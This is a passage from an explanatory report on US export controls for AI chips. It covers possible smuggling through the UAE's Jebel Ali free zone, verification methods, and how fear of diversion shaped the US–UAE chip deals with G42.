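People who work on export enforcement also treat the UAE as a transit country. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that in the typical pattern an exporter ships to "Turkey, UAE, or the Maldives", and the goods then go to Russia or China. He was talking about controlled technology in general, not AI chips. When BIS restated its licence rule for Chinese-headquartered companies in May 2026, it gave the UAE, Singapore and Malaysia as examples of where such a buyer might be, according to the law firm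 Greenberg Traurig. That shows BIS has thought about Chinese buyers in the UAE, but it isn't evidence that any of them smuggled chips.

BIS also has few export control officers abroad to look for diversion. Grunewald and Fist counted six for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and BIS has one post in Dubai for the Gulf. Congress has approved another $44 million for BIS, and the administration has asked for a budget of $450 million in 2027. The new overseas posts that Gerut mentions are in Taiwan and Finland, although Rybicki expects BIS to put agents in the UAE as well. Investigations usually take years, so a scheme that used Dubai in 2025 might not produce an indictment until 2028.

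Grunewald and Fist argue that a lack of detailed data on smuggling does not prove its absence. American chip companies have little legal incentive to find out where their products end up, BIS has little spare capacity, and independent researchers can't safely collect evidence inside China. This is a good argument about the total number of chips smuggled into China, because marketplace listings and sellers' own accounts show that large numbers are arriving. It is weaker for Jebel Ali, where there is no comparable sign that any chips are passing through.

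### Reasons for doubt

Until very recently, smugglers had a good reason to avoid the UAE. Sales of AI chips to the UAE have needed a licence since the October 2023 rules, while sales to Malaysia and Singapore generally did not. In the Los Angeles case over ALX Solutions, prosecutors say the declared destinations required no licence at the time, so the export papers looked valid when the goods left the United States. The same server declared for Dubai would have needed BIS's approval first. A smuggler could have shipped it through Malaysia to Dubai, but it is hard to see why anyone would add that leg when Malaysia already had working routes to China.

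Washington also approved few AI chips for the UAE before 2025, so there was little licensed stock in the country to divert. The exact number would help, because even one large data centre holds enough chips for a major smuggling case.

Large servers are also easier to trace than the components in most of the Iran cases. Each has serial numbers, and its owner may need the manufacturer's help to install and repair it. One Chinese order worth $120 million was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. A buyer can fool inspectors, as the Supermicro case suggests, but needs a plausible building and convincing dummy servers. A trader with a rented warehouse in JAFZA would struggle to explain where 2,000 servers had gone. Catching one smuggler can also expose years of earlier shipments, so a large, long-running route through Dubai is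 less likely to have stayed hidden.

The licensing difference between the two regions has narrowed. On 19 November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). No Gulf country is among the five, but the UAE was already under a licence requirement, so its absence is little evidence of how BIS views it. If the rule works, smugglers will look for other routes, and Dubai could become more attractive than it was when the known cases began.

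### AI accelerators sent to Russia and Iran

The best-known Russian case ran through India. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million in six months. They mention no stop in the UAE. This one company's shipments were worth more than twelve times all the microchips that Russian customs recorded as coming from the UAE in 2022.

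There is no similar public case of AI accelerators being sent to Iran. An Iranian buyer could presumably get a few AI servers through the Dubai forwarders who handle ordinary electronics, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

### What evidence could reveal a Jebel Ali route

Trade records can reveal chip smuggling when shipments are labelled accurately. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that investigates with public sources, used shipment records to trace Nvidia equipment to China through Vietnam and Malaysia. In early 2025 a Malaysian logistics firm exported two consignments under the labels "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". Few smugglers label their goods so openly, and Chinese sellers have described labelling their shipments as tea or toys.

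To find a similar route in Jebel Ali, an investigator would need to match servers entering the zone with boxes of about the same weight and number leaving for Hong Kong or mainland China a few weeks later. Dubai customs should hold records of both movements. BIS can see the filing for the original US export, but the public cannot. Nvidia's sales records could add serial numbers and buyers. US authorities recently sent the company subpoenas to help with criminal smuggling investigations, according to Emirates 24|7's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). No published investigation is known to have made such a match for Jebel Ali.

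End-use checks could show that chips are not where they should be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive. An inspector first needs a list of the chips that should be in the building, but BIS requires inventory logs only from certain data centres. After the Supermicro case, inspectors also need to check that the machines work. The most reliable test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with a cryptographic key stored inside it. BIS already conducts inspections, but it has no system for accrediting private auditors who could do many more.

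Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in China would have trouble meeting the deadline. They suggest starting in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. A round trip through optical fibre takes about 10 microseconds per kilometre of distance, so a reply from a chip in Hong Kong, nearly 6,000 kilometres from Dubai, would take at least about 60 milliseconds to reach a server in Dubai. A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is inconclusive because network congestion can also cause delays.

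Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Determined smugglers may get around it, for example by taking over a trusted server. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package to make the timing more precise, but have tested the idea only in simulation.

The method works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it would not detect a crated server sitting in a JAFZA warehouse or leaving for Hong Kong. It could flag a problem later, if the chip failed to come online at its declared data centre or responded from somewhere too far away. Investigators would still need shipping records to find out whether the chip had passed through Dubai.

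The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require location verification on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and it was still a bill when Avellar and Grunewald described it that September.

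## How did fear of diversion shape the US–UAE chip deals?

US officials have worried about three ways in which China could benefit from AI chips sold to the UAE. The chips could leave the country. They could stay in an Emirati data centre while a Chinese company rents them over a network (remote access). Or an Emirati company with Chinese partners could share the technology, or the AI models running on it, with those partners. The debate centred on G42 and hardly touched on free-zone traders. G42 is an AI group in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

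### The first safeguards, 2023 to early 2025

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised chip controls it had introduced a year earlier, mainly against China. BIS feared that Chinese buyers would get the chips through other countries, so it extended the licence requirement to several country groups. One of these, Country Group D:4, included the UAE because of concerns about missile technology. A separate requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

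Licences gave Washington leverage over G42, which had used equipment from China's Huawei and invested in Chinese technology firms. G42 said it was removing the equipment and had sold the investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies signed an assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, committing them to security and compliance rules. The agreement mainly addressed the risk from G42's Chinese partners, because Microsoft would now see how G42 handled American technology.

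In autumn 2024 BIS created a programme to approve trusted foreign data centres in advance. Applicants had to submit, among other things, rules on who could enter the building or log in to the machines, a monitoring plan, and a supply-chain plan that excluded prohibited vendors (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS would also consider whether the host government had given assurances about the technology's safe use. These requirements addressed all three risks, but only at sites that joined the programme.

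The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), went much further. It required licences worldwide for the most powerful chips and added a control on the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of certain advanced models. It also sorted countries into tiers and placed the UAE in the middle one, with a default limit equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. The cap limited the number of chips at risk if safeguards failed.

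That cap never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its staff not to enforce the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The 2023 licence requirement still applied to the UAE, so dropping the rule did not by itself permit any chip exports there.

### The 2025 partnership and the first deliveries

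President Trump visited Abu Dhabi that same week and announced an AI partnership. The two countries planned a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, starting with 1 gigawatt, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Press reports described a draft deal for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. This split was a safeguard because American companies would control most of the chips and decide who could use them. The UAE also promised to align its security rules with America's and to prevent diversion.

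Six months later, the US Commerce Department approved the first large sale to G42. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi company. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that each allocation would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. G42's allocation was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had sought.

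The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. Morgan Lewis notes that some UAE companies had built their own compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. G42's compute assurance framework is one of these. Such a system can help spot missing chips or suspicious customers, but G42 runs it, so its value as a check on G42 depends on what BIS can inspect.

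Fear of diversion was only one reason for the slow pace. Commerce reportedly held back approval while it pressed the UAE to make the investments it had pledged, according to Just Security. But the State Department also hinted at worries about sensitive technology. By early July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size.

### What changed in July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict trade because of chemical, biological and missile risks, and into A:5, a group made up mostly of close US allies. Members of A:5 can normally use more license exceptions. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reported that Abu Dhabi had sought such a change for years, but earlier administrations had feared that chips would leak to China.

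For AI chips, however, a new list of approved recipients matters more than the country group. The Federal Register notice names three kinds of recipient that can get chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but excluding state-owned companies and government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews their approval.
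- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can apply, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but BIS said it would look favourably on licence applications involving it.

Approval does not override the restrictions in Part 744 of the EAR on who uses an item and for what. A seller still needs a licence if the real recipient has a Chinese parent. It may also need one if it knows that a chip will train models for a Chinese company with a military-intelligence or weapons purpose (Covington, 2026).

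The rule treats Core42 and an unlisted Jebel Ali trader very differently, even if they order the same server:

| | Core42 data centre | Unlisted Jebel Ali trader |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | No licence needed before 6 April 2027 | BIS licence needed |
| Who checks the buyer before shipment | The seller, using the approved list | The seller, then BIS through the licence application |
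| Resale to another UAE company | Licence needed unless the new user is approved | Licence needed unless the new user is approved |
| Resale to China | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The trader could still legally place an order for Core42, or hold the server for a few days on its way to the data centre, because an intermediary does not have to be on the approved list. This makes a new kind of fraud possible, in which the trader shows the manufacturer a forged order from Core42. Before July, BIS would have reviewed a licence application for that sale. Now the manufacturer alone has to notice the forgery, and it cannot check the delivery address against the published list, which gives no addresses for G42 or Core42. A careful manufacturer could still call Core42 to confirm the order.

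### Did weaker chips become easier to buy?

Unlisted firms did not gain easier access to the weaker tier of controlled chips, those in paragraph "b" of the American entries. These chips had needed a licence for the UAE because the country was in D:4, so the requirement would have ended when the UAE left that group. BIS kept the requirement by naming the UAE in it. Covington and Morgan Lewis both read the rule this way, and Squire Patton Boggs says more generally that an unlisted UAE buyer "gains nothing" from the new status.

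The change may even have made some chips harder to buy. As of November 2024, a licence exception called Advanced Computing Authorized let sellers send these weaker chips to D:4 countries without an individual licence if they had a written purchase order. It also covered some powerful chips not meant for data centres, such as high-end gaming cards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out these terms in *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. If those terms still applied in July 2026, the UAE lost the exception when it left D:4. Neither Covington nor Morgan Lewis discusses this, and BIS may not have intended it.

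The licence requirement for the most powerful chips had a weaker legal basis. In July BIS relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide requirement, which was still in the regulations although BIS had stopped enforcing most of it. In November BIS formally withdrew the diffusion rule. It described new requirements for five other countries as additions to "the current license requirements", which suggests it meant to keep the one for the UAE.

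### Chinese customers in Emirati data centres

Renting a chip in the UAE may take only a contract and an internet connection, without the chain of false documents needed to move one to China. Until November 2026, renting was usually legal under US export rules. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Inspections and location checks could not prevent this remote use, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be.

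Washington had instead used conditions in individual export licences to limit Chinese customers. Just Security pointed out that the July rule removed those limits for new shipments to G42, because the shipments no longer needed a licence. This serious gap lasted about four months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed the remote-access gap on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s (95 eight-chip servers). Morrison Foerster explains that operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among data centres that function as one system.

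The rule also applies when a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived. Operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS put the restriction in Part 744, so G42 is not exempt even though it is on the approved list.

Some remote access will remain possible. A Chinese company can rent a few hundred H100s without reaching the threshold, or rent through a customer registered elsewhere. Operators have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, but chip smugglers already use front companies to hide who is behind a purchase. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. An operator may struggle to tell whether a customer that rents thousands of chips for recommendations is also using them to train a general-purpose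 model.

BIS can punish countries as well as the operator. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might downgrade their export-control status or restrict their imports. That gives the UAE a reason to police its data centres, since it could lose the place it has only just gained in Country Group A:5.

### G42's Chinese ties

The remote-access rule does little to stop an engineer from copying a model's weights or a supplier from installing compromised equipment. The Microsoft agreement, the removal of Huawei hardware and the security conditions on the 2025 licence were meant to reduce those risks. G42's new licence-free purchases carry no such conditions, although its existing security systems may still protect the chips.

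The main new safeguard is the deadline of 6 April 2027. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company, mostly owned by American investors. This would give US authorities more power over its management, but the rule does not define "U.S. companies". A new Delaware holding company run by the same people would be a much weaker safeguard than American control of the board and the data centres.

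Model weights have less legal protection than the diffusion rule would have given them, because the November rule also removed its control on weights. An American company can place a valuable model in an Abu Dhabi data centre without the special licence that the control might have required. Just Security argues that the July rule made theft harder to prevent by reducing what US officials can see and do in the Gulf. But the American companies on the list have strong reasons to guard their models and can choose not to host the most valuable ones there.

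### The case for the deals

The deals' supporters are most persuasive on physical smuggling. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in 2025 that advanced chips come in racks that weigh about two tons and are easy for inspectors to count. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so G42's full allocation of 35,000 would fill about 490 racks, which an inspector could count in a day.

Dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case could defeat a simple count, but G42 has more to lose than a front company. It wants a steady supply of new chips for years, and BIS can take it off the approved list at short notice. Diverting a few thousand chips would put that supply at risk. American companies running most of the planned data centres would have similar reasons to follow the rules.

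The administration also points to its wider relationship with the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE also promised to match its investments in AI data centres at home with investments in the United States. These are reasons to want the UAE as a partner, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop diversion, because a loyal military ally can still have poor control over what traders ship.

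### The case against them

Critics accept that racks are easy to count but doubt that the United States will keep checking them. They argue that BIS gave up its best tool when it exempted G42 from licences, because a licence let it set conditions before each sale. Just Security also found that the UAE made no new security commitment in return and no visible concession on its relations with China or Russia. It interprets the exemption as letting G42 buy millions of chips. The rules allow this until April 2027, but so far Nvidia's supply, the war and G42's own capacity have limited its purchases more than the law has.

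The Trump family's business ties add to the distrust. Before Commerce approved the 35,000 chips, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a stake of about $500 million in a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. Steve Witkoff is Trump's Middle East envoy. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called the investment corruption and urged the administration to reverse the chip sales.

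The investment gave the president's family a financial interest in good relations with G42's chairman. This makes official assurances about diversion harder to trust, especially when the security conditions are secret. The order of events does not prove that the investment bought the approval. The administration had other reasons to favour the UAE, and it kept G42 waiting for months after the May 2025 announcement.

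### Did anyone name Jebel Ali?

No US or Emirati official involved in the chip deals is publicly known to have named Jebel Ali, or free zones in general, as a diversion risk. The November 2025 approval and the July 2026 rule refer to the UAE as a whole. Negotiators may have discussed particular ports or zones in private.

The closest reference to Jebel Ali is in the July rule's explanation, where BIS says it works with UAE authorities to stop "illicit procurement networks" from exploiting the country's new status and its "highly connected multi-modal logistics network". That description would fit Jebel Ali, but also the country's airports and east coast ports. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes the passage to mean that BIS thinks this cooperation and its export control officer in the country reduce the risk. But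 Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) warns clients of "significant risks" of export-control and sanctions evasion in the UAE.
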